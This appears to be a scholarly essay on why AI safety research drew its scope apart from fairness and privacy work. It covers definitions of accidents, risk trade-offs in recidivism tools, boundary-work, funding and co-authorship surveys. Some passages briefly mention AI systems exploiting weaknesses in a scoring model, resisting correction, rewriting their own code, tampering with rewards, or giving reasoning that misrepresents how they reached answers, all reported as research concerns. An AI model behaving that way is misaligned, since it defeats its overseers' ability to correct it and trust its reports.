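The 2016 paper's ideal of not harming anyone a system affects would cover the people in the photographs, but its definition of an accident doesn't. Later researchers inherited the definition rather than the ideal. One of the definitions in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) still limits safety to preventing "unintentional harm to life or critical systems", which would exclude the database on grounds of both intent and type of harm.

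Varshney's account can include this case because he noticed that a correct prediction is not always the least harmful one, and that the harm depends on whose point of view the developer adopts. For the woman in hiding, a correct match is the worst result. The database has almost no risk if the loss function L counts only mistakes, but the risk may be large if L counts what happens to the people the database identifies, and nobody knows who will use the system in ten years. Varshney's definition leaves the choice of L to society. So far, courts and regulators have made that choice, and they disagree with each other.

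Harding and Kirk-Giannini include the database without any such adjustment. They cite the 2016 paper as an early statement of something like their own view, but the two views differ in this case because the paper's definition of accidents excludes deliberate harm.

| Case | An accident, as defined in 2016? | A safety failure for Varshney? | Within Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
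| Speech recogniser that fails on some dialects | Yes: distributional shift | In a clinic, probably; for casual dictation, no | Yes |
| Health programme that predicted costs | Yes: wrong objective | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that repeats private data | Yes: side effect | If the leak is serious enough | Yes |
| Face database that works as intended | No | Yes, if the cost to the people in it counts | Yes |

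The accident test therefore includes some fairness and privacy problems and excludes others. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could have covered, under its own definition, the fairness problems of the dialect gap and the health programme and the privacy problem of memorised phone numbers. The test excludes Clearview's database and a lender's knowing use of a model that refuses qualified Black applicants. The 2016 paper set aside fairness and privacy entirely, which its definition did not require.

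### When nobody agrees on the objective

The health programme counts as an accident only because its makers said it was meant to find patients with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that it was also meant to save money, and that predicting costs was reasonable for that purpose. The software predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Black patients with a middling score went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so a manager who cared only about the budget could say that the software had worked.

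COMPAS had no such statement of purpose to settle whether its behavior counted as an accident. It did not by Northpointe's own standard, but it would have for a designer who wanted equal error rates. Calling a tool badly designed if it fails any reasonable standard of fairness does not solve the problem, because Chouldechova's formula shows that every imperfect tool fails at least one such standard where base rates differ. Every such tool would then be an accident, and the word would no longer distinguish failures that a better designer could have avoided. The 2016 definition can be used to find out whether a system did what its maker wanted, but not whether the maker wanted the wrong thing.

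Varshney illustrated the difficulty with a loan. The applicant wants approval whether or not she can repay, the lender wants to approve only people who will repay, and society wants a system that does not discriminate. He observed that only the lender's goal matches the loss function developers normally use. Ordinary training therefore favors the lender without anyone having decided that it should.

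His account does make it possible to compare designs once someone has decided how bad each outcome is. For example, suppose a risk tool is used on two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. One version of the tool has equal error rates for both groups. The other uses a stricter cut-off for group B, so that 80% of the people flagged in each group will reoffend.

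| | Equal error rates | Equally reliable flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags in group A | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong flags in group B | 16 | 2 |
| Missed cases in group A | 10 | 10 |
| Missed cases in group B | 4 | 12 |
| Total wrong flags | 26 | 12 |
| Total missed cases | 14 | 22 |

If a wrong flag does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does *m* units, the version with equal error rates does 26 + 14*m* units of harm and the version with equally reliable flags does 12 + 22*m*. The two totals are equal when *m* is 1.75. A court that thinks a needless detention is as bad as a missed reoffender should prefer equally reliable flags, which do 34 units of harm against 40. A court that thinks a missed reoffender is three times as bad should prefer equal error rates, which do 68 units against 78.

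This makes some progress by turning an argument about the meaning of fairness into one about a number. A defendant in group B may still object that the total hides who is wrongly flagged, since 16 of the 26 wrong flags in the version with equal error rates fall on her group. Varshney's safety factor would address that complaint by limiting the ratio between the groups, but somebody has to choose the limit and which errors to count.

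Varshney's treatment of uncertainty helps with a different part of the COMPAS dispute, the possible bias in the arrest data. He lists wrong labels among the things that θ can represent. A developer could therefore look for the tool that performs least badly across a range of assumptions about police bias. Under the accident definition, she would instead work from a single intended goal and the available data.

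Of the three definitions, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's covers the most in ordinary cases, but it covers surprisingly little of the debate over what counts as unfair. Research on reducing wrongful detentions is plainly safety research by their standard. But they explain in a footnote that safety work assumes that some outcome is harmful and that researchers with enough information can measure whether it has happened. Work that challenges either assumption is often outside the field. As an example of a question that bears on these assumptions, they cite the debate over whether fairness in AI can be measured at all. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about which errors amounted to a wrong, so the central question in the best-known fairness dispute falls outside even this definition.

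They would not regard this as a defect, since they allow work to belong to several fields and think questions of power and legitimacy belong elsewhere. It does limit what merging ethics and safety teams could achieve. The merged team could measure both kinds of error in a risk tool and build either version of it, but a legislature or court would still have to decide how many needless detentions are worth accepting to prevent one more crime.

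## Why the line was drawn and what followed from it

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined accidents broadly enough to include a speech recogniser that fails on some dialects, so the definition can't explain why Amodei and colleagues put fairness and privacy on a separate list. The reason may be what other researchers were doing in 2016, what the authors feared most, whom they wanted to persuade, or who might pay for the work.

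### Boundary-work

Sociologists use the term boundary-work for the ways researchers mark what belongs to their field and what does not. Gieryn (1983) developed the idea in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* by studying which features of science scientists choose to advertise to the public. Philosophers, by contrast, had long looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Scientists have practical reasons to choose carefully what they advertise, because money, jobs and authority go to people the public regards as scientists.

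One of Gieryn's examples was John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. When Tyndall was arguing with the Church, which still called for national prayers against epidemics, he described science as a source of useful facts. When his rivals were engineers, who had built steam engines without much help from scientists, he described it as pure theory. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith for choosing the description that suited each argument, since science is both useful and theoretical.

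Gieryn expected a profession to engage in boundary-work when it wants to expand into territory that others claim, exclude rivals by calling them amateurs or frauds, or avoid blame for what other people do with its results. He thought specialties within science behave the same way.

Gieryn's account of boundary-work explains the line that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew against speculation about superintelligence better than the line it drew around fairness. Amodei and colleagues advertised their work as concrete and contrasted it with that speculation, which is the kind of flattering comparison Gieryn described. They made no such comparison with fairness research, which they called urgent and did not claim as their own subject.

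Two of Gieryn's other cases are closer to what happened with fairness. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept the phrenologist George Combe, who believed that bumps on the skull reveal character, out of a university chair and the city's scientific societies. Scientists later adopted some phrenological ideas about the brain without accepting Combe as a colleague. Critch and Krueger similarly borrowed methods from fairness researchers while classifying fairness as a "non-safety" issue. However, they were much more polite than the anatomists, and fairness research, unlike phrenology, is sound.

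The other case is a 1982 report from the American National Academy of Sciences. Its panel separated basic from applied research when arguing against government limits on what scientists could publish, but blurred the distinction when reminding legislators that basic research leads to new technology. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is similarly ambiguous, placing fairness outside "AI safety" in the introduction but among the "Related Problems in Safety" at the end. There is no evidence that Amodei and colleagues planned this.

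Boundary-work describes how researchers draw a line, but their motives can vary. The table lists five possible motives and the evidence that would help tell them apart.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Authors leave out whatever other specialists already cover | They include some subjects that have specialists and leave out others |
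| Attention to neglected problems | Agendas cover the least studied subjects | Crowded subjects stay in, or neglected ones stay out |
| Priority for catastrophe | Authors choose subjects by their bearing on extinction or similar disasters | They choose small accidents with no link to larger ones |
| Acceptance in machine learning | Authors describe the same work differently to sceptical colleagues | They leave out subjects those colleagues already respect |
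| Funders and social ties | The scope follows what funders want, and moves when they change their minds | People without such ties draw the same line |

### Division of labour and neglected problems

Amodei gave division of labour as a reason when he told Baum that not everyone can work on everything. The 2016 paper supports this explanation, because it also set aside security, abuse, transparency and policy, and nothing suggests that it singled out fairness and privacy.

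It is harder to argue that Hendrycks and colleagues left fairness and privacy out of their 2021 agenda simply because other researchers were already working on them. The agenda included defence against attackers and the detection of malicious users, although computer security also had plenty of specialists.

Neglect explains some of the problems chosen in 2016 better than others. Amodei and colleagues found little earlier work on side effects or reward hacking, but distributional shift already had a literature for them to review. In Critch's scores, which were personal estimates, fairness was more neglected in 2015 than either side effects or distributional shift. A count of papers might give a different order, but Critch knew the safety field well, and the scores don't support the idea that fairness already had enough attention.

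By 2021 the explanation was weaker still, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept defence against attackers on their agenda even though they gave it their lowest score for neglect. Hendrycks and a co-author later defended its place in a post in the series "Pragmatic AI Safety". They conceded that many researchers worked on it but pointed out that parts were still neglected. For instance, university researchers seldom had the computing power to study large systems, and few people studied unforeseen attacks. Fairness researchers could make a very similar argument about their own field.

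### Priority for catastrophe

The same post also gives the most direct account of motives. Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed "a full discussion of existential risk". They then revisited many of the same research areas, this time explaining how each might help prevent an existential catastrophe.

The second explanation accounts for why defence against attackers stayed in the agenda even though many researchers already worked on it. Hendrycks and his co-author imagined a future in which one AI system scores behaviour by how well it matches human values, and another tries to get the highest score it can. If the scoring system has weaknesses, the other system may find and exploit them, much as an attacker finds a few pixels to alter so that a program misclassifies a picture. Research on altered pictures is therefore useful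 practice for that problem. The post also includes fairness, in the form of impartiality, among the enduring human values it recommends teaching powerful models, because models that take morality into account would be far less likely to cause catastrophes.

One author's account of the 2021 agenda agrees with the importance scale in the paper's appendix, on which only reducing the risk of catastrophes earned credit. The priority it gave to preventing catastrophes explains that agenda better than division of labour or neglect does.

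The case is less clear for 2016. A robot breaking a vase is a minor accident, but Amodei thought that the disasters Bostrom described would come about through side effects and reward hacking in a more capable system, so he saw the broken vase as a small version of something much worse. The paper illustrated distributional shift with speech recognisers and wrong diagnoses, which fairness researchers also study, and this fault too might matter more in a powerful system. On this reading, the paper included a fairness problem when it illustrated a fault that could become more serious. But a paper organised purely by technical cause, with no regard to catastrophe, would have included the same examples.

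The priority given to catastrophe also seems unlikely to explain safety research in general. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates, all mainly about making AI safe. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction or rewriting its own code. Most of this research looks like ordinary engineering. However, the review stops in November 2023 and leaves out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss extinction at length. Its search terms would also miss papers on fairness or privacy that did not use one of those words.

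### Acceptance among machine learning researchers

David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, argued in a 2026 post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their work respectable. He said they did this by broadening the term to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gave "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as his example.

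Krueger thinks this partly succeeded, but with an unwelcome result. When he became one of the British AI Safety Institute's first research directors, he found that his counterpart, Yarin Gal, described his own field as AI safety but not as "AI existential safety". People mainly concerned about extinction had popularised the longer phrase to stop the shorter one from being diluted, and in 2020 Critch proposed keeping the two terms apart.

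An author who wanted machine learning researchers to read their work had good reason to write about cleaning robots rather than existential risk. Krueger told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had dismissed people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". In the same article, Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared the suspicion those people faced to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

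Krueger did not help write the 2016 paper and was giving his interpretation ten years later. Documents from the time partly support him. Olah complained that earlier discussion had been speculative, and OpenAI acknowledged that many researchers doubted whether safety research was possible. But Amodei discussed Bostrom's scenarios openly in a talk and an interview that same summer, so even if he chose his emphasis to suit his readers, he was not hiding his opinions from them.

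This explains well why Amodei and colleagues kept their distance from superintelligence, but it explains poorly why they left out fairness. Machine learning researchers were already publishing on fairness and privacy, and the White House was organising discussions of both. Including them would have helped authors who wanted to broaden "safety" until their colleagues found it respectable. Krueger recalls that some people did broaden it this way. They divided the field into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety", and counted AI ethics as short-term along with self-driving cars, although he considered the two areas almost entirely separate.

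### Funders and social ties

In the week that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, announced that it was "very excited" about the paper. It disclosed that four of the six authors were its friends and technical advisers. It also recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know which research on the risks of advanced AI it would most like to fund.

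The note proves that the ties were close, but not that the money influenced the scope. A technical adviser tells a foundation what is worth funding, so the authors may have influenced Open Philanthropy more than it influenced them. Amodei and Olah worked for Google, which hardly depended on grants. Weeks earlier, the White House had also separated safety from social effects in its workshops, for its own reasons.

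Funding is a more likely explanation of why the line lasted. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter on donors who try to prevent AI disasters, describes their efforts as "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". Transformer reports that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. Open Philanthropy and like-minded donors pay for many of the programmes that train new safety researchers. Students there will probably meet few people who study discrimination, whatever they think of the subject.

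Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the AI safety community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which grew out of concern for the far future and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). They studied how it maintains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They open with an undergraduate who joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and realises that the society's ideas are shaping what companies and governments think about AI.

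Shazeda Ahmed told Justin Hendrix in a podcast interview that money could draw in people who did not share these ideas (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his company collapsed in 2022, paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do safety research. In her account, the professors saw the money as just another grant and did not ask what the donor wanted to achieve.

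That fund came six years after the 2016 paper, so it cannot explain it. Many academic fields have prizes, career advice and donors with opinions, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics or other communities in depth, so they cannot show which of these habits are unique to AI safety.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that contains Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that social scientists had struggled to publish work about power in the AI industry. They said reviewers, including some in interdisciplinary computing, had objected that such papers were too negative about the community. The editors had sought out papers that had not found a venue, so they were bound to hear about rejections. But if they are right, critics were missing from computing conferences for reasons unrelated to any safety agenda.

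The clearest example of a funder moving the line comes from Britain, where the AI Safety Institute promised in 2023 to study bias, and the government department that paid for it announced in 2025 that the institute would not. There is no comparable example for the 2016 paper.

### Collaboration between the two fields

Researchers have since measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are, but no study has shown that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" caused the separation. That would require comparing the fields before and after the paper appeared in June 2016. The two largest surveys of papers cannot be used to compare them before 2018, and by then AI ethics had its own conferences.

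Safety researchers' publishing habits are another possible cause. According to Transformer, Krueger reported in 2023 that those outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Researchers who post their results on a forum instead will not meet fairness researchers at conferences, regardless of any scope statement.

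Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the gap in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and filtered them with 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model. That left 6,442 papers. They gave each one the score

safety keywords matched / all keywords matched,

so a paper that matched only safety keywords scored 1 and one that matched only ethics keywords scored 0. Fewer than 10% of the papers fell in between. They scored authors in the same way and studied who wrote with whom among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

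Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers each field's figure but is counted only once in the total. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been between the two fields.

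The measured gap is wide, but the real one is probably narrower. In the network, 51% of authors had matched keywords from both lists. The three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left these mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each to one side. In either case, the 83.1% figure is little help in understanding the half of the network that had worked on both subjects.

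Roytburg and Miller's other well-known finding needs more correction. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the links between the fields to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben has written with Chloe, the chain from Ana to Chloe passes through Ben. The 5% of authors with the most connections appeared in 88.1% of these chains.

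Nearly all of that concentration, which makes contact between the fields look very fragile, comes from a few people writing with a great many others, as in most sciences. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors, the same 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains. A better sign of separation is that a chain of five steps or fewer connects a safety researcher with an ethics researcher in 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

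Roytburg and Miller concluded that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their co-authorship data are consistent with this but cannot show why two people did not write together. They also left out preprints, journals and forum posts, and did not count citations, so a safety researcher who knew the fairness literature well would still appear isolated if she had never written a paper with a fairness researcher.

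### Subjects the two fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, both of which began in 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they started with the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and individual researchers, up to July 2025.

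The researchers used software to find words and topics that often occur together, and built lists of risks and remedies from the results, with 60 kinds of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One researcher then read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers in random order and gave each paper up to three categories. The first round used only the categories of the paper's own field, and the second used those of both fields. An ethics paper that fitted a safety category in the second round was evidence of overlap.

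| | Mostly in AI ethics | Mostly in AI safety | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Data collected without consent; no way to appeal against an automated decision; software that manages workers; environmental harm | Tampering with rewards; unsafe exploration; systems that improve themselves; written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer | Opaque models; poor benchmarks; weak governance; distributional shift; malicious use |
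| Remedies | Involving the people affected; finding and reducing bias | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; tracing its internal circuits | Learning human values; resisting attacks; explaining decisions; privacy methods |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the safety papers lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias, but that differential privacy and other methods of protecting data appeared in both sets of papers. A privacy method can be useful to a safety researcher who has no particular interest in privacy, as it was to Critch and Krueger. Such methods do not prevent non-consensual data collection, which remained a subject for AI ethics.

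Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also ask different questions about the subjects they share. When the data change, safety researchers tend to ask how much a system's performance falls, while ethics researchers often ask what happens to fairness. Safety researchers want to explain a model so that they can prevent failures. Ethics researchers more often want an explanation in order to hold someone accountable after a failure, or to give the person affected a reason she can act on.

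Bias is absent from the safety papers partly because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose them. When they added papers from companies such as Google and OpenAI, they excluded those that did not focus on AI safety. A Google paper on biased speech recognition could easily have failed that test, and the survey would then have found no research on bias because nobody had counted it as safety. They also excluded self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, where one would expect safety and bias research to overlap most.

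Over time, safety papers have grown closer in content to the average ethics paper, while ethics papers have not moved towards safety to the same degree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by converting each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound more alike. If the change is real, safety research has become less separate from ethics research while the public dispute between the two fields has got worse.

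They sort responses to the divide into four kinds. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other, as some people did after the 2023 open letter. Disengagement means refusing to discuss the disagreement, often by urging everyone to get on with the technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, each group acknowledges the other and carries on separately. Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly and working together on particular problems where possible.

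The scope statements of 2016 and 2021 are good examples of coexistence, since both "strongly support" research on fairness but leave it to others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in this because it keeps coalitions together, but they warn that problems belonging partly to each field may be neglected. Speech recognisers that fail on some accents are an example, since the experiment Amodei and colleagues proposed would have tested a program's confidence but not its fairness.

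Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging. Their survey shows that there are shared problems to work on, but not that bridging works better than the alternatives. They acknowledge that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would let companies look ethical or safe without changing anything. They also suspect that funding may be the main cause of the hostility, but did not study this.

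### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Crawford complained in 2016 that fear of superintelligence drew attention away from discrimination. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim on the public, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various dangers.

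The headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first experiment, the rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. The second experiment gave some support to Crawford's side, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. The same rating rose by 0.11, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely.

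In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias. It is weaker evidence about the main concern of Crawford and later critics, which was how researchers, companies and governments spend their time and money. A survey respondent can worry more about extinction without worrying any less about discrimination, but money a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other.

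Krueger worries about the opposite effect, that the association with bias has damaged efforts to prevent extinction. Racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. He thinks this made it easier for the Trump administration and technology companies to dismiss "AI safety" as "wokeness", along with widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He is not sure how well the tactic has worked. NIST's 2025 decision to delete "AI safety" and "AI fairness" together gives his view some support. British officials, however, evidently distinguished the two, since they dropped bias but kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks.
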